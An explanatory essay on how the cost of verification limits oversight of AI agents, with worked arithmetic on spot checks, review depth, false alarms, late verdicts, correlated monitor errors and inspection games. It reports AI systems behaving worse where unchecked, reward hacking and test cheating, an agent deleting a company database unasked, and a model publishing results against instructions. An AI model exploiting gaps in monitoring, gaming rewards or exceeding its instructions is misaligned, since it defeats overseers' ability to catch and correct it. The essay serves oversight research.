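# Oversight cost as a weakness: how expensive verification can give an AI system an advantage over its overseers

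## How can expensive oversight give the overseen system an advantage?

Overseeing an AI system means monitoring its actions closely enough to tell whether they are acceptable. The overseer may be a person, an organisation, or another AI system acting for them. Every check takes reviewer time, computing power or waiting time, so an overseer with limited resources must leave some actions unchecked or check all of them only briefly. The worry in AI safety is that the overseen system may benefit from these limits by coming to behave worse wherever checks are missing or brief.

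The problem is more pressing with AI agents, which edit files, run programs and fill in forms for long stretches without asking permission at each step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) treats this loss of supervision as part of what the customer is buying, since constant supervision interrupts long tasks with a stream of approval prompts. According to the paper, when the user stops watching, the work of checking moves to whoever sets the agent's permissions beforehand and whoever validates and repairs the results afterwards.

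### A coding agent and its reviewers

A hypothetical software company has a coding agent that takes 10,000 actions a day. An action might be a command, an edit to a file, or a finished change submitted for approval. Ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on the agent's work, for a total of 3,600 minutes.

Verification is the reviewers' task of finding out whether an action or output is acceptable, and the 3,600 minutes are their oversight budget, B. They have two things to decide. One is coverage, p, the share of actions they check at all. The other is depth, t, the time they spend on each check. If the agent takes N actions, the budget ties the two together:

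p × t = B / N

For this company, the right-hand side is 0.36 minutes, or about 22 seconds per action. The reviewers can spend that long on every action, six minutes on each of 600 actions (6% coverage), or an hour on each of 60 (0.6%). Spending six minutes on every action would take 60,000 minutes a day and about 167 reviewers.

The depth of a check matters because a reviewer can look at a harmful action and see nothing wrong with it. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a reviewer who checks a harmful action recognises it as harmful, and it normally rises with the time spent. The company's protection depends on the effective coverage, p × d, which is the chance that a harmful action is both checked and recognised.

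Oversight also has latency, a delay between an action and the result of its check. An agent that works around the clock at this rate acts every 8.6 seconds, so it takes about 40 further actions during a six-minute review. The company could make the agent wait for each verdict, but 240 six-minute waits fill an entire day, so a single agent could not get through the 600 checks the budget pays for. The company would have to run several copies in parallel, or let the agent carry on and accept that some verdicts arrive after the actions have taken effect.

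The value of a late verdict depends on what the overseer can still do about it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes oversight from control, following Cullen and Brennan's work on company boards. Oversight means monitoring what others do, while control also includes the ability to start, constrain or stop it. Reviewers who read yesterday's log have oversight, but they control only what they can still reverse.

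### The argument, and what would defeat it

The case for treating the cost of oversight as a weakness has five steps.

1. Checking an action costs something.
2. The oversight budget is smaller than the cost of checking every action properly.
3. Some actions therefore go unchecked, or get a check that is too light or too late.
4. The supervised system's behaviour comes to depend on which actions those are.
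5. Harm follows that thorough and timely checking would have prevented.

Only step 3 is close to a deduction. The other steps are claims about particular systems and overseers, and any of them can be false.

Some checks take negligible time and effort. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language within seconds and without a reviewer. Expensive oversight would not give the system an advantage if such checks covered everything the overseer cared about, but they rarely do. For example, a program can compile and still leak customer data.

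An overseer can also accept the extra work and check everything. The German magazine Der Spiegel (2026) reported that developers at Anthropic, by the company's own account, use AI to write more than 80 percent of the code for its AI systems, and that they must still check it line by line because the AI too often invents something that does not work. If they read every line carefully, step 2 is false at Anthropic, at least for code, and human reading speed limits how much AI-written code the company can use. But the article does not say how long they spend on each line, so they could be skimming, like a reviewer who spends 22 seconds on each action.

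Defeating step 2 takes less work if most actions don't need a check. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an action which only reads information may need no interruption, whereas one that changes something may need confirmation before it runs. Suppose 9,500 of the coding agent's 10,000 daily actions only read files inside a sealed test environment. Checking the other 500 at six minutes each would take 3,000 minutes, which leaves the company with time to spare. This works as long as someone has sorted the actions correctly and no harm can build up from steps that each look harmless.

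Overseers can also check results instead of actions. In the comments on a 2024 post about scalable oversight, one reader doubted that anyone could make sense of a single left turn by a maze-solving AI without seeing the whole route. Another commenter replied that in the maze it is probably enough to judge where the system ends up and how efficient the route was, provided nobody cares about the particular choices and bad side effects are very unlikely. Coding work only sometimes meets these conditions. A reviewer can judge a finished change as a whole, but commands the agent ran along the way may already have altered something outside that change.

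Late checks do no damage when the company can undo the action. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot recall an email. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that checkpoints belong before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, and that one placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". They reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems (46 research papers and 17 engineering, security and governance sources). Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, and the placement of checkpoints was clearly visible in 6. They chose the documents for their detail and counted only what was public, so unpublished checkpoints may well exist. Still, an outsider usually could not tell from public documents whether a given agent's checks come in time.

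### Reasoning about the gaps, and learning from them

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Gaps in checking are ordinary, and every accounts department has them. They become a much more serious weakness if the system behaves differently where the gaps are, which can happen in two quite different ways.

A system may reason about where checks fall. It may form an accurate picture of the reviewers' habits from its instructions or its surroundings, and act differently where it expects nobody to look. For this it needs an aim that conflicts with what its overseers want, and enough information to tell checked actions from unchecked ones. Take away either and this version of step 4 fails. Spot checks, which are checks of actions chosen at random, attack the information: a system that knows the company reviews 6% of actions still cannot tell which 6%. (It can still gamble on the other 94%, which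 turns the matter into a game between the two sides.)

An AI system can also gain this advantage without intending to. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. Suppose that during training the coding agent sometimes repairs a fault properly and sometimes only makes the symptom disappear, and that the reviewers, with 22 seconds each, give both the same mark. If the superficial repair is easier to produce, it earns that mark more reliably, and training strengthens it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of the task without doing the task as intended. It can happen even if the agent doesn't know that reviewers exist. The evaluation organisation METR ran tests in which agents often tried to cheat on very hard tasks. Discussing those tests, the podcaster Robert Wiblin similarly describes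 current training as teaching models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved the problem.

Rare checks do not have to mean weak training, however. The note *AI control on the cheap* sets out a correction. Let R be a cheap reward that is available on every trial, such as whether the software passes its tests, and let A be the score that a costly overseer would give. The trainer pays R every time. In a random fraction ε of trials the trainer also consults the overseer and adds (A − R)/ε. The average reward is then

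R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A

which is what the system would have received had the overseer judged every trial. The saving comes at the price of noise. Take a shortcut that passes the tests, so that R = 1, but that the overseer would score at −10, and let the trainer consult the overseer once in 100 trials. The correction is −1,100 on the rare occasions when it arrives. The average reward is −10, as it should be, but the standard deviation on a single trial is about 109. The shortcut has to turn up some 120 times before the noise in the average shrinks to the size of the average itself. Training of this kind can be expected to remove a frequent bad habit and may well miss an infrequent one.

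It also assumes that A is right. If six minutes is too short for the overseer to see what is wrong with the shortcut, then A equals R, the correction is zero, and sampling more trials at the same depth changes nothing. Random selection helps with actions that nobody reviewed, but not with a flaw that every reviewer overlooks, which can shape what the system learns no matter how honestly the overseer drew the sample.

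A system may work carefully where reviewers look and take shortcuts where they do not because it anticipates its reviewers, or because it learned their blind spots during training. An overseer who sees this pattern therefore cannot conclude that the system is plotting. Unpredictable checks with real consequences address the first cause, but the second requires better judgements during training.

Even then, step 5 can fail. An agent that has learned to write poor comments in files nobody opens does the company very little harm, and other safeguards may catch more serious faults before they do damage. The harm must also be something thorough checking would have caught. Otherwise, the company's review budget did not cause it.

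### Too expensive to check, or impossible to check

Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that people who discuss scalable oversight (methods that let limited overseers judge work too large or too difficult to check directly) usually picture an extremely powerful AI whose actions have properties that humans cannot understand. He accepts that this is part of the problem, but he thinks the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions. A human could eventually understand any one of them after a long investigation, but overseers don't have the resources to investigate them all. In that case, better methods help by reducing the resources needed for a given quality of oversight.

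Shlegeris bases his argument on what he calls the per-action oversight budget, the amount of human labour a project allots to overseeing each action. A project that must oversee many actions will set this amount far below its total budget, and the amount determines how subtle a problem the overseers can detect. In the coding company, a flaw that takes an hour to find will usually survive a six-minute check, although the reviewers could find it if they spent the hour. If they dropped everything else, they could give that one action 60 hours in a single day. For some actions even the entire project budget would fall short, and Shlegeris grants that for those it makes no difference whether one calls them unaffordable or impossible to oversee.

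He argues that the most important cases are those where an overseer could detect a dangerous action but checking would be too expensive, because much of the risk comes from early transformative models, the first with very large effects on the world, and these may not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape an overseer who spent the whole project's budget on checking it, but very plausible that it would escape one with a realistic budget per action. This is a forecast, and he offers no measurements to support it. It weakens as systems become more capable than their reviewers, because more of the actions that were too expensive to check become impossible to check.

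A reviewer can evaluate an AI's action without knowing the best possible solution. When a commenter asked what it would mean to understand an action, the reply described an AI that adds a feature to a program, runs tests and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate how good the change is and work out whether it does harm, for instance by adding a security hole. This requires some knowledge of the program and the purpose of the change.

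The distinction matters in practice because money helps with only one of the two problems. A company that suspects its reviews are too short can test this by giving a full day's review to a sample of actions that passed a six-minute check. If the longer review finds faults that the short one missed, the company has been paying for too little review time. If it finds none and harm still appears later, more hours of the same kind of review are unlikely to help.

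In training, overseers produce what Shlegeris calls labels, which are judgements such as a reward or a preference between two actions. He suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, developers might do best to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each. The company's reviewers could then produce 60 one-hour judgements a day instead of 600 six-minute ones, and could find a class of flaws that the shorter reviews miss, with no increase in the budget. He presents this as an open question and asks for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources put into it.

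He also distinguishes two ways oversight of a fixed quality can fall short. Its throughput may be too low, so the budget does not yield enough labels, or its latency may be too high, so the labels come too late. High latency leaves agents idle while they wait for a review of a potentially catastrophic action, and it makes online training, in which the system learns as it acts, less effective. Hiring ten more reviewers would double the coding company's throughput, but a six-minute review would still take six minutes.

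### Early arguments about the price

The disagreement over how expensive oversight is predates today's agents. One early exchange took place in the comments under Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), a post about how an AI might cope with unsolved problems in philosophy. Wei Dai was sceptical of designs in which an AI defers to a human overseer's judgement. The commenter who replied defended such designs as his own and was almost certainly Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose work the post criticises.

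The exchange turned to how much more productive an AI would be under an aggressive policy than under one that stays cautious and defers to its overseer. The designer guessed "1% cheaper or something, though probably less", which seemed far too low to Wei Dai. Suppose the AI invents an improvement to itself. A cautious overseer will want an explanation of why the improvement is safe, in terms a human can follow. Producing that explanation and waiting for the overseer to digest it could easily add more than 1% to the work of inventing the improvement, perhaps more than 100%.

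The designer replied that the overseer doesn't have to check every time. If a check uses 100 times the resources of the project it examines but happens with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it adds only 1% to the average resources used per project. Wei Dai answered that this saves less than it seems to, because the AI must still predict what the overseer would have said and model all the arguments that would have led to that answer. The designer disagreed, arguing that an AI that has found a good action should take it and work out how to justify it only if someone asks.

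Neither of them measured anything, and the designer called some of his remarks on the subject unusually wild speculation. His arithmetic is sound, but he also acknowledged that such rare checks rely on the AI's ability to find a policy the overseer will predictably approve of, which comes close to denying step 4. His low estimate of the oversight needed applies to a system whose behaviour does not depend on the gaps between checks. If it does, the overseer needs some further reason to think that one check in 10,000 is enough.

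The size of the figure matters because of competition. The essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* measures a system's efficiency against the cheapest system that can do the same task. According to the essay, society has a good chance of coping if safe systems are 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but a poor chance if the gap is tenfold, because resources put into the unsafe systems would then compound much faster. It estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply its owners' share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. The coding company faces the same pressure. A rival that reviewed nothing would save ten salaries, and one that spent six minutes reviewing each item would pay 167 salaries. Oversight budgets are small partly because they come out of earnings.

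Christiano later worked on the rare-check idea directly. In the project summary for a Future of Life Institute grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, he wrote that meaningful human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable, and proposed to study systems whose behaviour reflects what a human operator would have done if involved. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, the system consults a human with a very small probability each time it is about to act, and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the idea in ordinary machine learning terms. When labelling every case by hand is impractical, people can label a small random sample of the cases the system meets in use and keep training it on those.

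The name "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of five research problems that Christiano co-wrote. The paper defines it as the problem that arises when an objective is too expensive to evaluate frequently, so training has to rely on substitutes that are easier to evaluate. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. A user could judge the robot's work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot learns from a quicker measure, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that pushes the dirt under a cabinet scores as well on that measure as one that removes it. People are fully able to do the longer inspection, which puts the 2016 definition closer to Shlegeris's view than to the picture he was arguing against.

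## How much does partial checking catch?

With six-minute checks, the coding company's reviewers cover 6% of the agent's actions. Suppose a reviewer who spends six minutes on a harmful action recognises it half the time, so d = 0.5. The effective coverage is then 0.06 × 0.5 = 3%, and a single harmful action goes undetected 97% of the time.

When the agent takes several harmful actions, each of them has to escape. If the company picks its checks at random, and success or failure on one harmful action has no bearing on the next, the chances multiply. One action escapes with probability 1 − pd, and all k of them escape with probability (1 − pd)^k. The chance that the reviewers catch at least one is therefore

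1 − (1 − pd)^k

If each harmful action has a 3% chance of being caught, reviewers have a 78% chance of catching at least one of fifty (1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78). They are more likely than not to catch at least one if there are 23 harmful actions, and the chance reaches 95% at 99. At the checking rate of 1 in 10,000 from the 2013 exchange with Wei Dai, the system would have to take about 6,900 harmful actions before reviewers were more likely than not to catch one, even if the checks never missed anything.

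### One large harm and many small ones

Whether 3% is enough depends on how the harm is divided. Suppose the agent would make 500 mistakes costing $1,000 each, but the company stops it and repairs the fault as soon as a reviewer catches one. On average, about 32 mistakes get past the reviewers first, so the company loses around $32,000 of a possible $500,000. If the agent instead makes a single mistake that costs $500,000, the same reviewers on the same budget miss it 97% of the time, and the expected loss is $485,000.

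Spot checks limit repeated harm to roughly 1/(pd) actions' worth, however long the agent continues, but only if the company acts on what it finds. They give almost no protection against a harm that needs only one action. Reviewers can expect to catch one or two out of fifty harmful actions, and the other 48 or so stay in place unless the company then searches for them.

Arms-control proposals for AI use the same arithmetic. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a scheme for verifying rules on large-scale AI training, in which chips occasionally record what they are training and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. The inspectors need to find only one chip with an incriminating record. If a share h of the chips carries such a record, the sample that gives them a probability P of finding one is about

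ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − h)

The paper's full formula also accounts for how often the chips make records and how long the training lasts. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors need about 24,300 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days of its end. A run about 30 times larger requires 771 because it leaves traces on far more chips.

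Chip inspections are a favourable case for partial checking because the most serious violations are also the ones random checks are most likely to catch. A coding agent can delete a customer's records with one command, so its serious violations don't necessarily involve more actions, or a higher chance of being caught, than its minor ones.

### How long should each check take?

Making each review more careful can leave the company less safe. At thirty minutes a check, the budget allows 120 checks a day, or 1.2% coverage. Suppose the longer review raises d, the chance that a check recognizes a harmful action, to 0.9. Effective coverage is then 1.08%, and the chance of catching at least one of fifty harmful actions falls from 78% to 42%.

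The general rule follows from the budget. As long as the reviewers cannot cover everything, p = B/(N × t), and so

p × d = (B/N) × d(t)/t

A higher p × d improves the odds for every value of k, and the overseer's choice of depth does not affect B/N. Random checks should therefore use the depth that maximises d(t)/t, the detection probability per minute of review. This is 0.083 for six-minute checks and 0.03 for thirty-minute checks.

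Shorter checks are not always better under this rule. At 22 seconds per action, reviewers could look at everything, and they would catch more than with six-minute checks if they recognised more than 3% of harmful actions. They might not, because a reviewer may need several minutes to learn what a change is for before noticing anything wrong with it. In that case, d(t) stays near zero at first, then climbs steeply and flattens out, and the best depth is where one more minute adds exactly as much to d as the average minute so far.

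However, d also depends on the kind of harm. Six minutes of review might reveal a subtle security hole only 5% of the time, while thirty minutes still reveals it 90% of the time. The quick check's effective coverage then drops to 0.3%, and its chance of catching at least one of fifty such holes drops to 14%, compared with 42% for the thirty-minute check. With these figures, the quick check is better only if its d is above 0.18.

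| Daily use of the 3,600 minutes | Chance of catching at least one of 50 obvious harms | Chance of catching at least one of 50 subtle harms |
|---|---|---|
| 600 six-minute checks | 78% | 14% |
| 120 thirty-minute checks | 42% | 42% |
| Half the time on each kind | 64% | 29% |

An overseer who knew the mix of harms could average d over it. If nine in ten harmful actions are obvious and one is subtle, the six-minute check has an average d of 0.455, or 0.076 per minute, which is more than twice the figure for the thirty-minute check. Six minutes is then the right choice if a subtle harm does no more damage than an obvious one, but not if subtle harms cause most of the damage, or if the supervised system adapts and comes to favour whatever quick checks miss. If the system adapts, the overseer can't plan around a fixed mix, because the mix changes with the depth of the check.

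An overseer who expects the worst case has to judge each review depth by the type of harm it handles worst. In the table, that means comparing 14% with 42%, choosing thirty-minute reviews, and accepting that more of the obvious harms will get through. The company's own records will make this choice look wrong, because reviewers can only log the flaws they recognised, and a year of six-minute reviews will leave out any flaw that takes longer to see.

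### Buying labels on a budget

The same trade-off arises in training. Shlegeris called for research on it in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, and Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied it three months later in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*.

Their main experiments trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is right. They priced a correct label at a fictitious $1. A weak label, which came from a much smaller model and was often wrong, cost $0.10. For each budget they tried different mixtures, training the model on the weak labels first and on the correct ones afterwards. Averaged over three tasks, the best mixtures were these:

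| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels, because they are right more often than not and a handful of correct labels is too few to learn from. With a large budget, it was best to buy only correct labels. In between, it was worth buying both, because weak labels taught the model the task up to a point, and correct labels were worth buying once more weak ones stopped helping. At $257, the best mixture was about half the money on each kind.

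Mallen and Belrose also tried using the correct labels on the examples where the half-trained model's predictions were least certain. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, a difference small enough to be noise, and made no difference at $1,025. Adding two worked examples to the model's prompt helped more at some budgets, with a gain of five points at $65.

The results lend some support to Shlegeris's suggestion of buying fewer and better labels for larger models. On a set of exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because they could not control how OpenAI trained its model. All three models are also small or old by the standards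 of 2026.

A weak label resembles a six-minute review, but label errors do less damage in a training run than review errors do in a day's work. A model can learn the right lesson from labels that are wrong 30% of the time, provided the errors don't all point the same way. When a reviewer misses a harmful action, correct reviews of other actions don't make up for it. The experiments also measured average accuracy on familiar tasks, so they cannot show how much weak labels hurt performance in rare, subtle cases. The paper leaves open what happens when a system must be more than 99% reliable, and how closely the experimental tasks resemble work that challenges human experts.

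Other research on labelling budgets has also favoured labelling more items over labelling each item more thoroughly when the aim is good average performance. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, when using a fixed budget of noisy labels to find the more accurate of two classifiers, it is best to collect one label each for more samples rather than take a majority vote on fewer. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports that search systems trained with the same number of labels ranked results better when the labels covered more queries than when they marked more of the relevant passages for each query.

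*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method in which an AI labels everything and human experts relabel the cases where it is least certain. The method guarantees, with high probability, that the share of wrong labels stays within a chosen limit. This is useful for building a dataset but can be useless for catching harm. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, marking every action as acceptable misses all the harmful ones with an error rate of only 0.001%.

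### The cost of false alarms

Even an overseer who can check everything has trouble when harmful actions are rare, because false alarms can far outnumber true ones. Suppose the coding company buys a monitor, an automated checker that reads all 10,000 actions a day. It flags 80% of harmful actions and 1% of acceptable ones. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, then over ten days the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and an average of 0.8 true ones, or about 1,250 false alarms for every true one.

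Reviewing a hundred alarms a day takes 600 minutes at six minutes each, which is a sixth of the reviewers' time. At thirty minutes each, it takes five sixths. Even at six minutes each, the reviewers spend 125 hours for each true alarm. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions they review, the company spends 250 hours for each one it confirms.

A more sensitive monitor would barely help, because even one that never missed a harmful action would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 125. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even if the detector catches all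 20, its false-alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

Axelsson believed that a security officer in that position would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even on days when there was time to investigate them all. He had no measurements of this, and his figures for the site were informed guesses. But the arithmetic applies whatever the exact figures, as long as the thing an overseer is looking for is much rarer than the checker's mistakes.

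Human spot checks also produce false alarms, but fewer of them. Reviewers who wrongly flag 1% of what they read will raise six false alarms in 600 checks, which a company can handle. The monitor raises more because it checks everything. The company has to decide which of the monitor's alarms, if any, to spend its budget on passing to people.

### Verdicts that arrive too late

The detection formula counts a catch even if it comes after the damage is done. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, in about nine seconds. The founder described 30 hours of disruption, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails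 fix that*, says the agent treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. A six-minute review that began at the same moment as the deletion would have finished more than five minutes after the data was gone.

Railway recovered the database. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway changed the API's behavior within days, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour window for deletions made through either the website or the API.

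To include such a delay in the formula, let r be the share of catches that come early enough to prevent or reverse the harm. The protection from checking is then p × d × r. For an immediate and permanent deletion, a review the next morning has r = 0. With a 48-hour window, the same review has r = 1, without the company hiring anyone. The window doesn't change p or d, so it helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. The owner of a live database would notice within minutes that it was gone, even without a review. But a command that deletes old tax records would probably go unnoticed for the full 48 hours, because spot checks at 3% effective coverage would miss it and nobody else would be looking.

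Some actions cannot have an undo window. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that published its results on a public site, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Little harm resulted because the leaked results described a better way to train a small language model, but customer data would have spread just as fast.

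Slow verdicts also weaken the protection against repeated harm. Suppose all fifty of the agent's harmful actions fall on one day and the verdicts arrive the next morning. The reviewers still have a 78% chance of learning that something is wrong, but too late to stop any of the fifty. The ceiling of 32 mistakes rises by the number of further mistakes the agent can make while the verdict is pending.

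### When the misses come together

The 78% figure also depends on independence. With random selection, checking one action has almost no effect on the odds of checking another, but nothing guarantees that detections are independent. Fifty harmful actions by one agent may well contain the same flaw, and a reviewer who doesn't know that flaw will miss it every time.

Suppose the reviewers always recognise half of all kinds of flaw and never recognise the other half. The detection probability for a flaw of unknown kind is still 0.5, and a single harmful action still escapes 97% of the time. But if all fifty actions share one flaw, the chance of catching at least one is now

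0.5 × (1 − 0.94^50) ≈ 48%

and it can never rise above 50%, even if the agent repeats the action for years. Measuring d on a mixed collection of flaws would not reveal the difference, because both companies would score 0.5.

A harm that takes several steps can be even harder to catch. OpenAI found that in long-running work "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. If a harm takes five steps and only someone who sees all five can recognize it, randomly checking 6% of actions will select all five less than once in a million times. Checking more individual actions is a poor remedy. OpenAI instead built a monitor that follows the work from start to finish and can pause it. Human reviewers could likewise sample entire sessions, but they would do fewer checks and each would take much longer.

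An overseer might also add a second checker to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two fail on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If the checkers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a harmful case with probability

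m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful actions would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, and 8.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of about that size when they had 15 language models judge true and false statements. Choosing two models from different families, as is usually advised, lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal states. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share depends on each checker's own miss rate (the first term of the formula) as well as on the correlation, so a different but less accurate partner can leave the overseer no better off. Judging fixed statements is simpler than reviewing an agent's work, where the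 correlations could be higher or lower.

More accurate checkers miss less, but their errors overlap more, so adding a second one helps less than its own accuracy suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities grow.

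More expensive judges don't reliably make different errors from cheap ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns only probabilities, with language models that reason before answering and cost 16 to 325 times as much. All of them graded the same 5,003 items, which people had also graded. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the expensive judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have. Some of these may not be real errors, since most of the AI judges graded more harshly than the people did, and the people may have followed unwritten conventions.

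The result still matters for choosing between quick and thorough checks. The thirty-minute review was worth including in the table because it caught subtle flaws that the six-minute review missed. If a check uses 300 times as much of the budget and fails on the same cases, d is unchanged and the budget covers one three-hundredth as many actions.

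## What happens when both sides adapt to the cost of checking?

Reviewers can easily plan for a coding agent that takes fifty harmful actions regardless of how often they check its work. But a system that responds to checking will do more harm where checks are rare, and an overseer who finds nothing wrong for months will usually start to check less. The rate of harm and the rate of checking then depend on each other.

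In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) analysed the offender's half of this problem. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Catching offenders costs money (about $500 for each major felony reported in the United States in 1965), so a society that wants to keep its total losses low will let some offences go unpunished. Becker therefore asked how many offences a society should permit.

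His offenders treat the chance of conviction like the chance of rain, as something that doesn't depend on how people behave. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that police respond to what people do, and have little reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. He called ignoring this response the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

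In an inspection game, one player chooses whether to violate a rule, and the other chooses whether to spend resources on a check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these games to the study of arms control in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied them to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

### Why neither side can settle on one choice

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to an AI system that answers questions and a second that decides whether to audit the answers. Suppose the overseer gains 10 for catching a violation and loses 2 for each check. The supervised system gains 1 from every violation and loses 5 if a check catches it. Each side's payoffs are in its own units, so the 10 and the 5 are not comparable. Suppose for now that checks never make mistakes.

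| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| System violates | System −4, overseer +8 | System +1, overseer 0 |
| System complies | System 0, overseer −2 | System 0, overseer 0 |

In every cell of the table, one side would do better by switching. If the overseer always checks, the system does better by complying. Once the system always complies, the overseer saves 2 per action by not checking. Without checks, the system gains 1 by violating, and once it violates, the overseer gains 8 by checking again.

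The cycle stops only when the payoffs are extreme. If a check costs more than catching a violation is worth, the overseer never checks and the system always violates. If checks are free, the overseer can check everything and the system complies. If the system gains nothing from violating, it complies without any checks. In that last case, the system's behaviour does not depend on gaps in checking, so the argument from the cost of oversight fails at its fourth step.

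### The rates at which both sides stop adjusting

Between these extremes, the only stable arrangement is for the system to violate and the overseer to check unpredictably, each at a particular rate. If the overseer checks a share p of actions, the system can expect 1 − 5p from a violation and nothing from complying. It prefers to violate when p is below 20%, prefers to comply when p is above 20%, and is willing to do either at 20%. Similarly, if a share v of actions are violations, a check gains the overseer 10v − 2 on average, which is zero when v is 20%. The two sides stop adjusting when the violation rate and the checking rate are both 20%.

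Agarwal and colleagues give the general result, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium:

compliance rate = (catch reward − check cost) / (catch reward + false-positive cost)

check rate = gain from violating / penalty spread

The penalty spread is the system's reward when it passes minus its reward when a check catches it, here 5. The false-positive cost is what the overseer loses by challenging acceptable work, not counting the cost of the check itself. It was zero in the example.

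Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, because each rate has to be the one that leaves the other side indifferent. This has odd consequences:

| Change to the example | Violations | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty spread doubles to 10 | 20% | 10% |
| Check cost halves to 1 | 10% | 20% |
| False-positive cost rises to 1 | 27% | 20% |
| Checks recognise only half of violations | 40% | 40% |

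In this model, the cost of checking determines how often violations occur. When false positives have no cost, the violation rate equals the check cost divided by the reward for catching a violation. Lowering the check cost reduces violations because the overseer will keep checking even when there is less to find.

Heavier penalties reduce violations at first but leave the long-run rate unchanged, a result known as the paradox of penalties. With a spread of 10 and checks still at 20%, the system loses 1 on average from each violation, so it stops violating. The overseer then finds nothing and cuts back on checks until they fall below 10%, at which point the system gains from violations again. Tsebelis shows that rewards for good behaviour end the same way. They make compliance more attractive for a while, but then the police relax and the old rate of offending returns.

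The overseer also does badly at equilibrium. Suppose the catch reward of 10 is the harm that a catch prevents. At equilibrium the overseer does equally well by checking or not checking, so the total loss is the same as if nobody checked. With violations in 20% of actions and a harm of 10 each, that loss averages 2 per action, which equals the cost of one check. An overseer who checks only when it seems worthwhile therefore does no better than one who checks every action. If each violation did ten times the damage, violations would fall to 2% and the loss would still be 2 per action.

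Researchers disagree about how far to trust these results. The basic game assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and choose at the same time. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same conclusion about penalties with two richer models, one in which each side lacks some information about the other and one in which they have more options. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game from research on criminal justice, mostly British, and concluded that severity can affect offending, though less reliably than crime prevention. The paradox holds only if the penalty doesn't change the overseer's payoffs. If the police keep the fines, a larger fine raises their reward for catching a violator, and violations fall.

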